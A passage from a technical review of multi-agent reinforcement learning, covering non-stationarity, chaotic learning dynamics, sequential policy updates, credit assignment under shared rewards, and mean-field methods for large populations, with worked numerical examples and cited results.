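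Fingerprints alone may not be enough. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding the exploration rate and training progress to the state delayed the collapse of cooperation but did not reliably prevent it. The agents shared one network, so learning from one situation could still interfere with behaviour in another. PPO avoids most of the staleness by discarding each batch after a few updates, so it needs more fresh experience.

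### Learning that never settles

When every agent keeps responding to the others' latest changes, learning may go on indefinitely without reaching an equilibrium. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied how often this happens in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Their players repeatedly play a one-step game with randomly generated payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every action and repeats two steps:

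1. It reduces its old scores by a fraction α, then adds the payoff that each action would earn on average against the others' current policies.
2. It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), so a larger β means a stronger preference for high-scoring actions.

The researchers simulated games with two to five players, starting from 500 random points for each setting. Simulating larger games needed too much computer memory, so the researchers used methods from statistical physics to calculate what happens with more players when each has very many actions.

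If the players' payoffs are unrelated, learning reaches a single stable point only when α/β is above √(e(N − 1)), where e is about 2.72. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten, 16 for 100 and 52 for 1,000. Larger values of α/β make behaviour more random. A player choosing between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1 picks the better one 65% of the time at the two-player threshold, but only 52% of the time at the 100-player threshold.

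Below the threshold, learning is usually chaotic when the players' payoffs conflict, but it still settles at one of many possible stable points when the payoffs are well aligned. In this model, the main danger for a team with a shared reward is therefore settling at a poor stable point, as in the penalty game, rather than changing endlessly.

Later studies examined a version of Q-learning in which the exploration rate plays the same role as α/β. According to *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023), it converges in any game with enough exploration, and any positive amount is enough in coordination games. In other games, the amount needed depends on which agents affect each other. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that the required rate rose linearly with N when every agent interacted with every other, but did not rise when each agent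 interacted only with its neighbours in a ring.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) extended this to random networks in *Convergence and Connectivity*. Each pair of agents was linked with a fixed probability, and linked agents played a small game. The exploration rate that guarantees convergence depended mainly on the expected number of neighbours, not on N. In simulations of one game with 5% of pairs linked, an exploration rate below 2 was enough for more than 150 agents to converge, with about seven neighbours each. With 75% linked, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents, who had about 18 neighbours each.

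Part of this effect arises because an agent's payoff is the sum over all its neighbours, so agents with more neighbours can gain or lose more. If agents received the average instead, the rate that guarantees convergence in a fully connected network would no longer grow with N. The results therefore support a limit on the total influence of other agents, which is often, but not always, larger in a larger population.

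The same issue arises when drivers choose between two roads. The delay on road A equals the number of cars on it, and the delay on road B is twice the number of cars on it, so the delays are equal when two thirds of drivers take A. Drivers start evenly split, and after each day they multiply their odds of choosing A by exp(0.1 × (delay on B − delay on A)). With ten drivers, A's share rises to 62% on the second day and then approaches two thirds. With 200 drivers, the initial difference in delay is twenty times as large, so over 99.99% choose A on the second day and under 0.01% on the third.

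Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*. For a broad class of learning rules and any fixed learning rate, learning on two roads like these becomes chaotic when the population is large enough, unless the game is fully symmetric. Each road's average share of traffic over time still converges to the equilibrium, but drivers face heavy congestion on individual days. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) found in *The route to chaos in routing games* that gradually reducing the learning rate may not help if demand grows at the same time.

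### Updating agents in turn

One remedy is to let each agent respond to the changes others have just made. In the example with means of −0.25 and 0.25, suppose the first agent moves to 0.75 before the second decides. The second agent now gains by raising its mean, so it moves to 1.25 and the expected reward becomes about 0.94.

HAPPO, the algorithm that Kuba and colleagues developed from this idea, collects one batch of experience and updates the agents one at a time in random order. The first agent updates much as it would in PPO. Each later agent multiplies the advantages by the ratio of the earlier agents' new joint action probability to their old one, so joint actions that have become more likely get more weight. In an idealised version with exact advantages, the team's return never falls and the joint policies approach Nash equilibria, though these may still be poor.

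HAPPO beat IPPO and MAPPO on simulated robots whose body parts were each controlled by a separate agent, and the lead of a related algorithm, HATRPO, grew with the number of agents. On three StarCraft maps, HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO all won 100% of games, so those results don't show which is best.

Taking turns becomes slow in large teams because the updates cannot run in parallel, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) notes. A team of 1,000 agents would need 1,000 consecutive updates per batch. The combined ratio is also a product over all earlier agents, so it becomes erratic for the same reason as the replay weights. Taking turns also works poorly with parameter sharing. If agents share weights, updating one changes the others before their turn, a problem that Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous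 multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

Agents could instead collect fresh data after every update, so that each one faces a fixed environment while it learns. But with N agents, each then learns from only 1/N of the data, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Order Matters*. Their comparison of theoretical bounds implies that, in the worst case, changing every policy by a given amount takes about N times as much experience whether agents collect fresh data or reuse one batch. If every agent changes by a small amount d, the estimated gain grows with Nd. When agents reuse one batch, the penalty grows with N²d², so d has to shrink in proportion to 1/N. With fresh data, the penalty grows only with Nd², so d can stay the same, but each round needs N batches.

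Wang and colleagues developed a compromise, A2PO, which reuses one batch but corrects each agent's advantages for the changes that earlier agents made. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on four benchmarks.

The order of turns can also matter. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) considers players who take turns switching to their best action. As the number of players grows, the share of games in which they reach a stable joint action falls towards zero if the order is fixed, but approaches 100% of the games that have such a joint action if the order is random. This favours HAPPO's random order, although HAPPO's agents take limited steps instead of switching straight to their best action.

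### What a central critic can fix

A critic that takes the state and every agent's actions as input removes one source of non-stationarity, since the probability of the next state given these inputs does not change as the agents learn. But the critic still has to predict returns under the agents' current policies, so its target changes as those policies change.

The critic's input also grows with N. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) limits the input to the K nearest agents, which keeps its size constant. This is sensible for robots in a warehouse but could miss an important distant agent.

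Evidence on the benefits of a central critic is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on four StarCraft maps and concluded that the choice of critic may matter less than limiting the size of updates. Those maps did not include the battle with 27 marines where MAPPO had its largest lead in earlier tests. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studied teams in which the learning algorithm controls only some of the agents. A critic that also received information about the uncontrolled teammates always did at least as well as one that covered only the controlled agents, and often did better. But *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a simulation of the European carbon market, used IPPO with cautious settings for its main results, partly because a central critic's memory use grows substantially with the number of agents.

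### When non-stationarity is the main limit

Independent learners often do well, even though nothing guarantees that they will. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates their success with similar agents, shared parameters and frequent rewards. Under these conditions, agents tend to improve together and get feedback quickly enough to keep up with each other.

Some benchmarks may also be too easy to expose the problem. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues found in a case study that agents trained together could succeed through fragile conventions, which failed when the agents met partners that did not adapt (*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, 2025). The same networks learned more robust behaviour when the task required it. The researchers later developed tests of whether a benchmark demands real coordination and applied them to IPPO and MAPPO in 37 scenarios (*Probing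 Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, 2026).

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) tried to identify when non-stationarity causes failure. Q-learning agents moved around square grids towards a single goal. The experiment covered 19 combinations of grid size and density, ranging from 2 to 288 agents, and ran each combination with 50 random seeds. The agents shared one network but had ID numbers.

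Agents cooperated stably on small, sparse grids, and success fell as either grid size or density increased. Learning settled quickly with 16 agents on a 16 × 16 grid, but with 18 agents on a 24 × 24 grid, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered, so the number of agents alone did not explain the difference. Yamaguchi attributes the repeated collapse and recovery to agents' changing policies.

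This explanation is plausible but not proven. Yamaguchi measured non-stationarity indirectly, through the variance of the Q-learners' prediction errors, which can have other causes. The variance stayed low when the agents had no ID numbers, but removing the numbers also made it harder for agents to take on different roles, and stable cooperation disappeared. Success also required every agent to reach the goal, which is harder for large groups. A more direct test would compare agents whose teammates keep learning with agents whose teammates have stopped, at several values of N.

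Non-stationarity no longer appeared to be the main obstacle in the most crowded grids, where agents filled at least a quarter of the cells. Yamaguchi's measure of it fell in these grids, but the agents remained jammed and the gradients became much noisier late in training.

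## Credit assignment: what a shared reward tells each agent

Gradients can be noisy even when no teammate is learning. Teammates still draw their actions at random from their policies, and a shared reward mixes the effects of their actions and the agent's own. As the team grows, each agent can infer less from the total reward about whether it acted well.

### One reward for N contributions

In a simple one-step task, each of N agents chooses between a right action and a wrong one. A right action adds 1 point to the team's reward and a wrong one adds nothing, so an agent's contribution doesn't depend on what the others do. But each agent receives only the team's total. At first, every agent picks each action half the time.

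Let xⱼ be agent j's contribution compared with its average, which is +½ for the right action and −½ for the wrong one. Suppose agent i's policy has a single weight, the log-odds of choosing the right action. Then ∇ log πᵢ also equals xᵢ at this starting point. If the critic correctly predicts an average reward of N/2, the gradient estimate from one episode is

xᵢ × (x₁ + … + x_N) = xᵢ² + xᵢ × (sum of the other agents' xⱼ).

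The first term is the agent's own signal, and it always equals the true gradient, ¼. The second term is noise that averages zero and has a variance of (N − 1)/16. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore √(N − 1) times the signal, or three times with ten agents and about 32 times with 1,000.

Averaging over episodes reduces the noise. With 100 episodes per update, an agent's weight moves in the right direction more than 99.9% of the time in a team of ten, but only about 84% of the time in a team of 100 and 62% in a team of 1,000. Dividing the reward by the team size would not help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

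Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a more general result. They compared two gradient estimates for agent i. One uses the value of the whole joint action, and the other uses the average of that value over everything the teammates might have done. The first has more variance, and the excess is at most

(N − 1)ε²B² / (1 − γ²).

Here B is the largest possible size of ∇ log πᵢ, and ε is the largest difference any one agent's action can make compared with its average action. In the one-step game, B and ε are both ½ and the denominator is 1, so the excess equals the bound. In other tasks the excess may grow more slowly.

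*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gives the total variance as roughly σ²_self + (N − 1)σ²_others. If the second term dominates, the batch must grow in proportion to N − 1. A task that needs 10,000 samples per update with ten agents would need about 1.1 million with 1,000 agents.

In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) also conclude that variance grows roughly in proportion to team size. They suggest this is why Yu and colleagues needed much larger batches for PPO on multi-agent tasks. However, their bound grows with N² if every agent's term has the same variance. Linear growth requires the errors in those terms to be mostly independent.

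Parameter sharing can remove the problem in a simple case. If all the agents share one weight and the same action is right for everyone, their gradient estimates add up to (x₁ + … + x_N)². The signal is then N/4, and the noise is about 1.4 times the signal in any large team, so the batch does not need to grow with the team. This doesn't hold for teams whose members have to learn different things.

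### When only complete success counts

A sum is a fairly easy team reward to learn from. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, analysed a much harder one, in which N agents again choose between two actions with equal probability, but the team receives 1 point only if all of them choose action 1.

As with the robots lifting a piano, the N agents rarely all succeed in the same episode; here the probability is 0.5^N. If any agent fails, the gradient estimate for that episode is zero and the agents learn nothing from it.

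In the all-or-nothing game, the variance shrinks as the team grows, because nearly all the estimates are zero. Learning still gets harder, as it does with sums, because it depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. The signal falls in proportion to 0.5^N, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only in proportion to the square root of 0.5^N. The table compares the two games. "Episodes needed" is the number of episodes that brings the noise down to half the size of the signal.

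| Agents | Sum: signal | Sum: noise | Sum: episodes needed | All or nothing: signal | All or nothing: noise | All or nothing: episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 36 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 4,092 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 76 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 | 4.2 million |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.49 | 396 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The signal-to-noise ratio falls slowly in the first game and exponentially in the second. The bound from Kuba and colleagues holds in both because it limits only the variance.

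Lowe and colleagues state their result for a slightly different reward, which the team receives when all the agents choose the same action, whichever it is, but their proof covers only the version above. With the reward they state, the true gradient at the starting point is zero because the two ways of agreeing are equally good, so there is no right direction to find.

Credit assignment can fail even with two agents. In one of the paper's experiments, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends a message to a listener, who has to go there. If the speaker sends the right message but the listener goes the wrong way, the low reward discourages the speaker from sending that message again. The listener reached the target in 84% of episodes with the paper's own algorithm, MADDPG, compared with 14% to 32% with five standard single-agent methods. MADDPG's central critics take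 in every agent's actions, so they can distinguish a bad message from a bad response to a good one.

This success doesn't contradict Kuba and colleagues' finding of more variance when the critic values the whole joint action, because they assumed that both kinds of critic were exact. In practice, a critic that averages over teammates' actions has to learn that average from noisy returns, so some of the noise moves from the policy's updates into the critic's.

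### Learning from individual rewards

No algorithm can entirely avoid the problem if it learns only from the team's reward. Bagnell and Ng proved this in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, using the game in which each agent has one right action and the team's reward is the average of the agents' individual rewards.

There are 2^N possible answers to the question of which action is right for each agent, but each trial reveals only one of N + 1 possible team rewards. After m trials, a deterministic algorithm can have seen at most (N + 1)^m different sequences of rewards, so it can choose among at most that many policies. If m is too small, none of those policies will be good enough in some versions of the game. To come within 0.05 of the best possible average reward, which is 1, the algorithm needs at least

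m ≥ (0.32N − 1.39) / ln(N + 1)

trials. A similar argument covers algorithms that make random choices. The minimum is 7 trials for 100 agents, 47 for 1,000 and about 2,800 for 100,000. If a city with 100,000 traffic signals could run one trial a day, it would need nearly eight years. Bagnell and Ng's own rougher estimate for such a city, which ignores the constant and the logarithm, is on the order of 100,000 days.

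If each agent could see its own reward, one trial would be enough for a team of any size, because an agent that received 0 would know that its other action was right. For tasks with random outcomes and many steps, Bagnell and Ng proved that the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. All the agents learn from the same trials, and larger teams need more of them only because at least one agent is more likely to get misleading data.

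This second result depends on stronger assumptions. Each agent's next state must depend only on a small, known group of neighbours, and exploration must cover every combination of the neighbours' states often enough. The number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. The method also produces only a model of the environment, so someone still has to compute a good joint policy from it.

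Bagnell and Ng also simulated a ring of computers that were more likely to fail when a neighbour had failed. Agents that learned from the reward in their own neighbourhood needed about the same amount of experience at every size tested, including rings of more than 100 agents. With the global reward, the amount needed grew roughly in proportion to N. Similarly, in Craftax-MA, returns varied less with team size when agents kept their own rewards.

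Individual rewards can still conflict with the team's reward, so the local learners in the ring of computers were not guaranteed to find the best joint policy. Some tasks also have no natural individual rewards, because the only result is whether the team won or lost.

### What would have happened otherwise

A designer can instead calculate each agent's share of the team's reward. Difference rewards, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001, compare the actual reward with the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken some default action cᵢ, such as doing nothing:

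Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, **a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

If the team's reward is a sum of the agents' contributions, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms, so subtracting the second term from the first cancels them. In a one-step task, the subtraction also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the second term does not depend on agent i's action.

The method also works when agents interact in simple ways. Yang and Liu use a congestion game in which each of N agents assigns one unit of work to one of N resources, such as servers. A resource with load x and capacity c costs the team x²/c. If the default is to withdraw the unit of work, the agent's difference reward is −(2x − 1)/c. On a server with three jobs and a capacity of 1, the cost is 9 with the agent's job and 4 without it, so the difference reward is −5. This reward depends on the load at that server, no matter how many other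 servers there are.

The second term is the reward for an outcome that never happened, so the designer needs a reward formula or a simulator to compute it. In a longer task, a different action would also have changed later states, so a full comparison requires simulating the rest of the episode again for each agent.

Difference rewards can also be uninformative. In the all-or-nothing game, if the default is the wrong action, Dᵢ is 1 only when everyone succeeds, so the signal is as rare as before. If two robots hold the same door open, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero, even though the team needs one of them.

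COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, estimates a similar comparison with a central critic instead of a simulator. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and subtracts the average value of agent i's alternatives, weighted by how often its policy chooses them:

Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, **a**₋ᵢ, a′).

Kuba and colleagues proved that this removes N from their bound if the critic is exact. The excess variance is then at most ε²B²/(1 − γ²), where ε refers only to agent i. But Yang and Liu list COMA's variance as growing in proportion to N. The game with a summed reward shows that Kuba and colleagues are right when the critic is exact, because the teammates' contributions cancel. A real critic, however, has to learn each agent's contribution from the team's reward, so Bagnell and Ng's limit applies to its training.

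COMA is also sensitive to an agent's own exploration. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA subtracts the probability-weighted average, 11.7, which gives advantages of −9.7, −10.7 and 88.3. The agent rarely tries the valuable action, so most updates are small and a few are much larger.

Their remedy is a baseline that gives more weight to rare actions. In this example the baseline rises to about 44, and the variance of the gradient falls from 1,015 to 673. Adding it to a multi-agent version of PPO raised the win rate on one StarCraft map from zero to 90%. On the map with 27 agents, it reduced the variability of the gradient's size by 40%. However, the PPO they compared it with lacked the usual advantage estimator, so the zero win rate is not a fair measure of standard MAPPO.

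### Splitting the team's value among agents

VDN, or value-decomposition networks, learns a separate value for each agent and assumes that the values add up to the team's:

Q_team = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N).

VDN trains the sum of the agents' values to match the team's return. Suppose two agents' values are 3 and 2, and the team's return is 7. The update raises both values, because a single episode cannot show which agent produced the extra 2 points. VDN can separate the agents' contributions only after training on many different combinations of actions.

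In the game with a summed reward, estimating individual rewards from the total is a regression with roughly N unknowns, so it takes roughly N trials even without random noise. In one of Bagnell and Ng's experiments, a learner that used such a regression did significantly better than a gradient-based method with the same information, but it needed more experience than a learner that could see the individual rewards.

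QMIX allows more complicated combinations. A mixing network computes the team's value from the agents' values and the state, under the condition that raising any agent's value never lowers the team's:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Q_N, s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

Under this condition, the agents maximize the team's estimated value if each picks its own highest-valued action, so they never have to compare joint actions. VDN has the same property.

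QMIX fails when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same time. In the penalty game, left is better than middle if the partner plays right, but worse if the partner plays middle. QMIX has to rank the two actions in the same order in both cases, so it cannot represent these rewards correctly. A central critic without this restriction could represent them, though the agents might still settle on middle, the safe action.

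The all-or-nothing game does satisfy QMIX's condition, since choosing action 1 never lowers the reward, but successes are just as rare as before.

### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. The VDN paper calls this the lazy agent problem. It often starts when one agent learns faster than another.

Suppose one warehouse robot has learned to deliver ten parcels an hour. When a second robot starts learning to move around, it gets in the way, and the team's total drops from ten to eight. With enough practice, the second robot would raise the total to 15. But its early attempts lower the shared reward, so it learns to stand still and never gets that practice.

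Noise can have a similar effect in a large team. When the rest of the team does better than expected, the update reinforces whatever an agent was doing, even if it was doing nothing. These errors average out over enough data, but with small batches an agent may stop exploring before they do. Yang and Liu saw MAPPO policies commit similarly early with only five agents. In runs with many updates per batch, the policies settled on nearly fixed, poor actions within 50 to 70 episodes and did not recover.

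Difference rewards and COMA's baseline help with the second cause, because they remove credit for what teammates did. They don't help with the first, because the clumsy robot really does reduce the team's deliveries. The robot needs a reason to practise, such as a reward for its own deliveries early in training. OpenAI Five's team spirit setting did this by starting with mostly individual rewards. Doing nothing can also be the right choice, as it was for most agents in the larger Commons Harvest groups.

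### Ignoring teammates an agent does not affect

When each agent has its own reward but the goal is to maximise the total, agent i can estimate the effect of its action on each agent j's future reward, Aᵢⱼ. Its update is then

∇ log πᵢ × (Aᵢ₁ + Aᵢ₂ + … + Aᵢ_N).

If agent i's action has no effect on agent j's future reward, Aᵢⱼ adds only noise. Partial reward decoupling removes such terms. If a robot in a fleet of 1,000 affects only itself and its eight nearest neighbours, nine of its 1,000 terms remain.

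Kapoor and colleagues use a critic to identify which terms to remove. For each agent, the critic predicts future reward from that agent's own state and action and a weighted combination of information about the other agents. It learns the weights during training, and they change with the situation. If the prediction for robot 7 gives robot 3 a weight close to zero, robot 3's action probably doesn't affect robot 7's reward, so robot 3 can leave that reward out of its update. An earlier version of the method used a fixed cutoff, but Kapoor and colleagues found that scaling each term according to its weight worked much better.

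The new version also needs less computation. The earlier one needed up to N critic evaluations for each of N agents, or up to a million for a team of 1,000. The new one uses a second critic to predict the relevant rewards together, so the computation grows only in proportion to N.

Combined with MAPPO, the method learned faster and reached higher final performance than MAPPO, QMIX, COMA and HAPPO on several tasks, including StarCraft battles. It also tended to avoid MAPPO's spikes in gradient variance. A version for tasks with only a shared reward also improved on MAPPO.

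The method is less useful when every agent affects every other, because there are few terms to remove. Removing many small effects can also introduce a large error. A driver who delays 1,000 others by one second each causes almost 17 minutes of delay in total, but the effect on each driver may look small enough to ignore.

### Using an analytical model to guide each agent

Engineers often know what a good overall state looks like, even if they don't know what each agent should do to reach it. For example, queueing theory recommends spreading work across servers in proportion to their capacity. Yang and Liu's method, descent-guided policy gradient, turns this knowledge into a separate signal for each agent:

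1. It describes the system by a list of quantities **x**, such as the load on each server.
2. It uses an analytical model to calculate a reference **x̃**, such as the ideal load on each server.
3. It works out how agent i's action changed **x**, and calls this change **z**ᵢ.
4. It replaces the agent's advantage with (1 − α) × Adv − α × (**x** − **x̃**) · **z**ᵢ, where α sets how much weight the model gets.

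Suppose an agent sends a job that needs four processor cores to a server whose load is ten cores above its reference. The product in the last step is 4 × 10 = 40, which lowers the advantage. If the server's load is five cores below its reference, the product is 4 × (−5) = −20, which raises the advantage. Like a difference reward, this signal depends on the part of the system the agent affected, so it does not become noisier as the team grows.

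Yang and Liu first measured the noise in the congestion game, where they could calculate the true gradient exactly. The variance of the ordinary policy gradient rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, roughly a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents. The variance probably grew faster than the number of agents partly because each agent also had more resources to choose from as the number of agents grew. The variance of the model's signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

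They then compared complete algorithms on a simulated computing cluster in which N agents assign jobs to N servers. The score penalises waiting jobs and energy use, so values closer to zero are better. With two agents, MAPPO and IPPO matched the new method. The table shows the scores for larger teams.

| Agents | Descent-guided method | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
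| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

Growing noise would produce this pattern, but the evidence has limits. Yang and Liu ran the baselines themselves, and in about 20 tuning runs with two or five agents they could not get MAPPO and IPPO to learn competitive policies with neural networks. They therefore used simple linear models for all three methods in this comparison, and gave the baselines 500 training episodes and their own method 200. Noise from a single teammate is unlikely to explain the failures with two agents. Yang and Liu also blame the task, in which servers differ, job sizes vary widely and the arrival rate keeps changing.

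Their method also had information that the baselines lacked. In one run with five agents, they gave MAPPO a shared bonus for balancing the servers' loads, but the bonus was too small to have much effect. A difference reward would have been a better comparison because, in the congestion game, it depends on the same load and capacity as the model's signal, and its variance doesn't grow with N either.

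The descent-guided method, using neural networks, ran with up to 1,500 agents. With 1,500 agents in the computing cluster, it came within 10% of its final training reward after about six episodes on average, or around 35 minutes on a laptop. It scored −10.41, compared with −10.66 for Best-Fit, a central rule that places each job on the fullest server with enough room. Best-Fit was slightly better with 100 agents or fewer. In a second task, where 1,500 power generators had to meet changing demand cheaply, the method scored −13.83, compared with −18.15 for a central controller that planned one step ahead.

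The 1,500 agents shared one network, with an ID number for each agent, so there was only one learner. In the larger clusters, each agent chose a group of similar servers, and a fixed rule then picked a server from that group. With 1,500 agents, each agent chose among 75 groups of 20 servers.

The method also relied mostly on the analytical model. Yang and Liu set α to 0.9 for all teams of 100 or more in the computing cluster and for every team in the power task. Their proof that the variance stops growing with N requires α to approach 1 as the team grows. At a fixed α of 0.9, the ordinary gradient still contributes 1% of its variance. That contribution is about 57 with 1,500 agents in the congestion game, and it keeps rising with N.

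They also proved that the guidance creates no new stopping points for learning, provided that moving towards the reference always improves the team's return. If the reference is wrong, a large α can steer the agents towards a poor result. For power generation, the reference is the cheapest way to meet current demand, so it closely matches what the reward measures. There is no comparable formula for the ideal positions of 11 footballers.

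## Methods that reach thousands of agents by assuming structure

Descent-guided policy gradient reached 1,500 agents because its designers could calculate a good overall state. Other methods reach large numbers by making an assumption about how agents affect each other, such as that agents are interchangeable, that an agent's influence fades with distance, or that the task splits into single-agent problems. Under the right assumption, the hardest part of learning no longer grows with the number of agents, but each assumption rules out many tasks.

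### Replacing the other agents with an average

Mean-field methods replace the other agents with a summary of what they do. A driver choosing a route, for example, needs to know only how many cars are on each road. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to simplify Q-learning.

Normally, agent j's Q-function takes in the whole joint action. Yang and colleagues assume instead that the function is an average of terms for pairs of agents, one for each of agent j's Nⱼ neighbours:

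Qⱼ(s, **a**) = (1/Nⱼ) Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ).

They then replace each neighbour's action aₖ with the mean action āⱼ, a list of the shares of neighbours that chose each action. If three of four neighbours point up and one points down, āⱼ is 75% up and 25% down. The differences between the individual actions and the mean add up to zero, so only smaller errors remain, and

Qⱼ(s, **a**) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ).

With five possible actions, the network takes five numbers for the agent's own action and five for the mean action, which is the share of neighbours taking each action, whether the agent has ten neighbours or 10,000. The network can still learn that a road jams once more than half the cars take it, but not that one neighbour's action matters more than another's, because its input doesn't include which neighbour took which action.

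Training repeats three steps:

1. Each agent chooses an action, given the state and its neighbours' previous mean action. Actions with higher Q-values are more likely.
2. Each agent calculates its neighbours' new mean action.
3. Each agent receives its reward r and moves Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ) a fraction α of the way towards r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is the return it expects from the next state.

In the paper's small example, nine agents on a grid point up or down. Each receives between −2 and 2 points, depending on how many of its four neighbours point the same way. Suppose an agent's estimated value for pointing down is 0.82 when all its neighbours point down. If it points down in that situation and receives 2 points, a learning rate of α = 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82), or about 0.94. The agent needs only ten such estimates, one for each combination of its own action and the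 number of neighbours pointing up, whereas a table of all nine agents' joint actions would need 512.

Yang and colleagues proved that these values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium if every one-step game the agents meet in training has an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point. They call this condition strong, but they report that learning seemed to work without it.

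"Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" tests two mean-field methods on Gaussian Squeeze, a task similar to that of traffic controllers releasing cars onto a main road. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward peaks when the numbers add up to about 445, however many agents there are. With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000, the mean-field methods still learned, while four others, including a variant of MADDPG, did not learn at all.

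This comparison exaggerates the effect of N because the larger game is also much harder to explore. A hundred agents choosing at random reach a total of about 450, so they have almost nothing to learn. A thousand reach about 4,500, where the reward is practically zero, and must find a much lower total before they get useful feedback.

In MAgent battles between armies of 64, mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, and the methods ranked in the same order with 8, 144 and 256 agents. However, independent Q-learning did far better than a mean-field actor-critic, so using an average did not always help.

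### When the average is a poor guide

Theorists often let the number of agents, N, grow to infinity. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "mean-field game" only for problems in which self-interested agents seek a Nash equilibrium. If a designer instead chooses one policy to maximise the whole population's reward, the problem is called mean-field control.

The solution of a mean-field game consists of a policy and a population distribution. The policy is the best response to the distribution, and the distribution is what results when every agent follows the policy. Solving the game doesn't require tracking individual agents.

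A real population is finite, so its distribution differs by chance from the ideal one. If each driver takes road A with probability one half, the share on road A typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points with 100 drivers, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. These chance differences cause the usual mean-field error, which is of order 1/√N.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how this error builds up over H steps. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two population distributions. When L is not exactly 1, the most an agent can gain by deviating from the mean-field solution is of order

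H²(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N).

If L is below 1, chance differences die out and the bound grows only as H². If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with H.

They also constructed a game in which the exponential growth really happens. The mean-field solution keeps the population evenly split between left and right, but the rules multiply any imbalance by about five every two steps. With 10,000 agents, an initial imbalance of about 1% grows to 5% after two steps and 25% after four. A hundred times as many agents would delay this by only about three steps. For the mean-field solution to remain a good approximation, the number of agents, N, must grow roughly in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of steps. 2^H is about a million for 20 steps and 10¹⁵ for 50.

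In a discounted version of the game with γ = 0.99, the error may shrink only in proportion to N^−0.0145. Multiplying the number of agents by 10,000 might then reduce it by only an eighth, compared with 99% under the usual 1/√N rule. This kind of failure cannot happen if the population affects agents' rewards but not their movements.

Mean-field games can also be hard to solve, even for a planner that knows all the rules. Yardim and colleagues proved that the general problem is PPAD-complete, which puts it in the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with many players. Known fast methods need further assumptions. Some require monotone rewards, which typically means an option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it.

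The agents must also follow the same rules, and their effect on each other can't depend on which agent is which. If there are several types of agent, designers can keep a separate average for each type, but each average then covers fewer agents. With 1,000 agents split equally among ten types, the chance error within each type is the same as in a population of 100.

Mean-field methods suit commuters choosing among roads, where a driver's delay depends on the number of cars, but not robots lifting a piano together. Each robot may need a particular grip, and if two robots swap grips, the lift can fail even though the share of robots using each grip hasn't changed.

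### Planning for 10,000 agents from recorded data

Li, Wang and Jin (2026) applied the mean-field idea to as many as 10,000 agents in *Mean-Field Diffuser*. Their system trains offline, using recorded episodes instead of interacting with the environment.

It uses a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. Image generators use the same technique, but here the examples are trajectories, each listing one agent's states and actions over the next H steps. The system plans as follows:

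1. It starts with about √N trajectories of pure noise, or about 100 for 10,000 agents.
2. It removes the noise gradually, adjusting each trajectory to the others and steering them all towards higher predicted returns.
3. At set points it splits each trajectory into several, until every agent has one.
4. Each agent takes the first action in its trajectory, and the system plans again.

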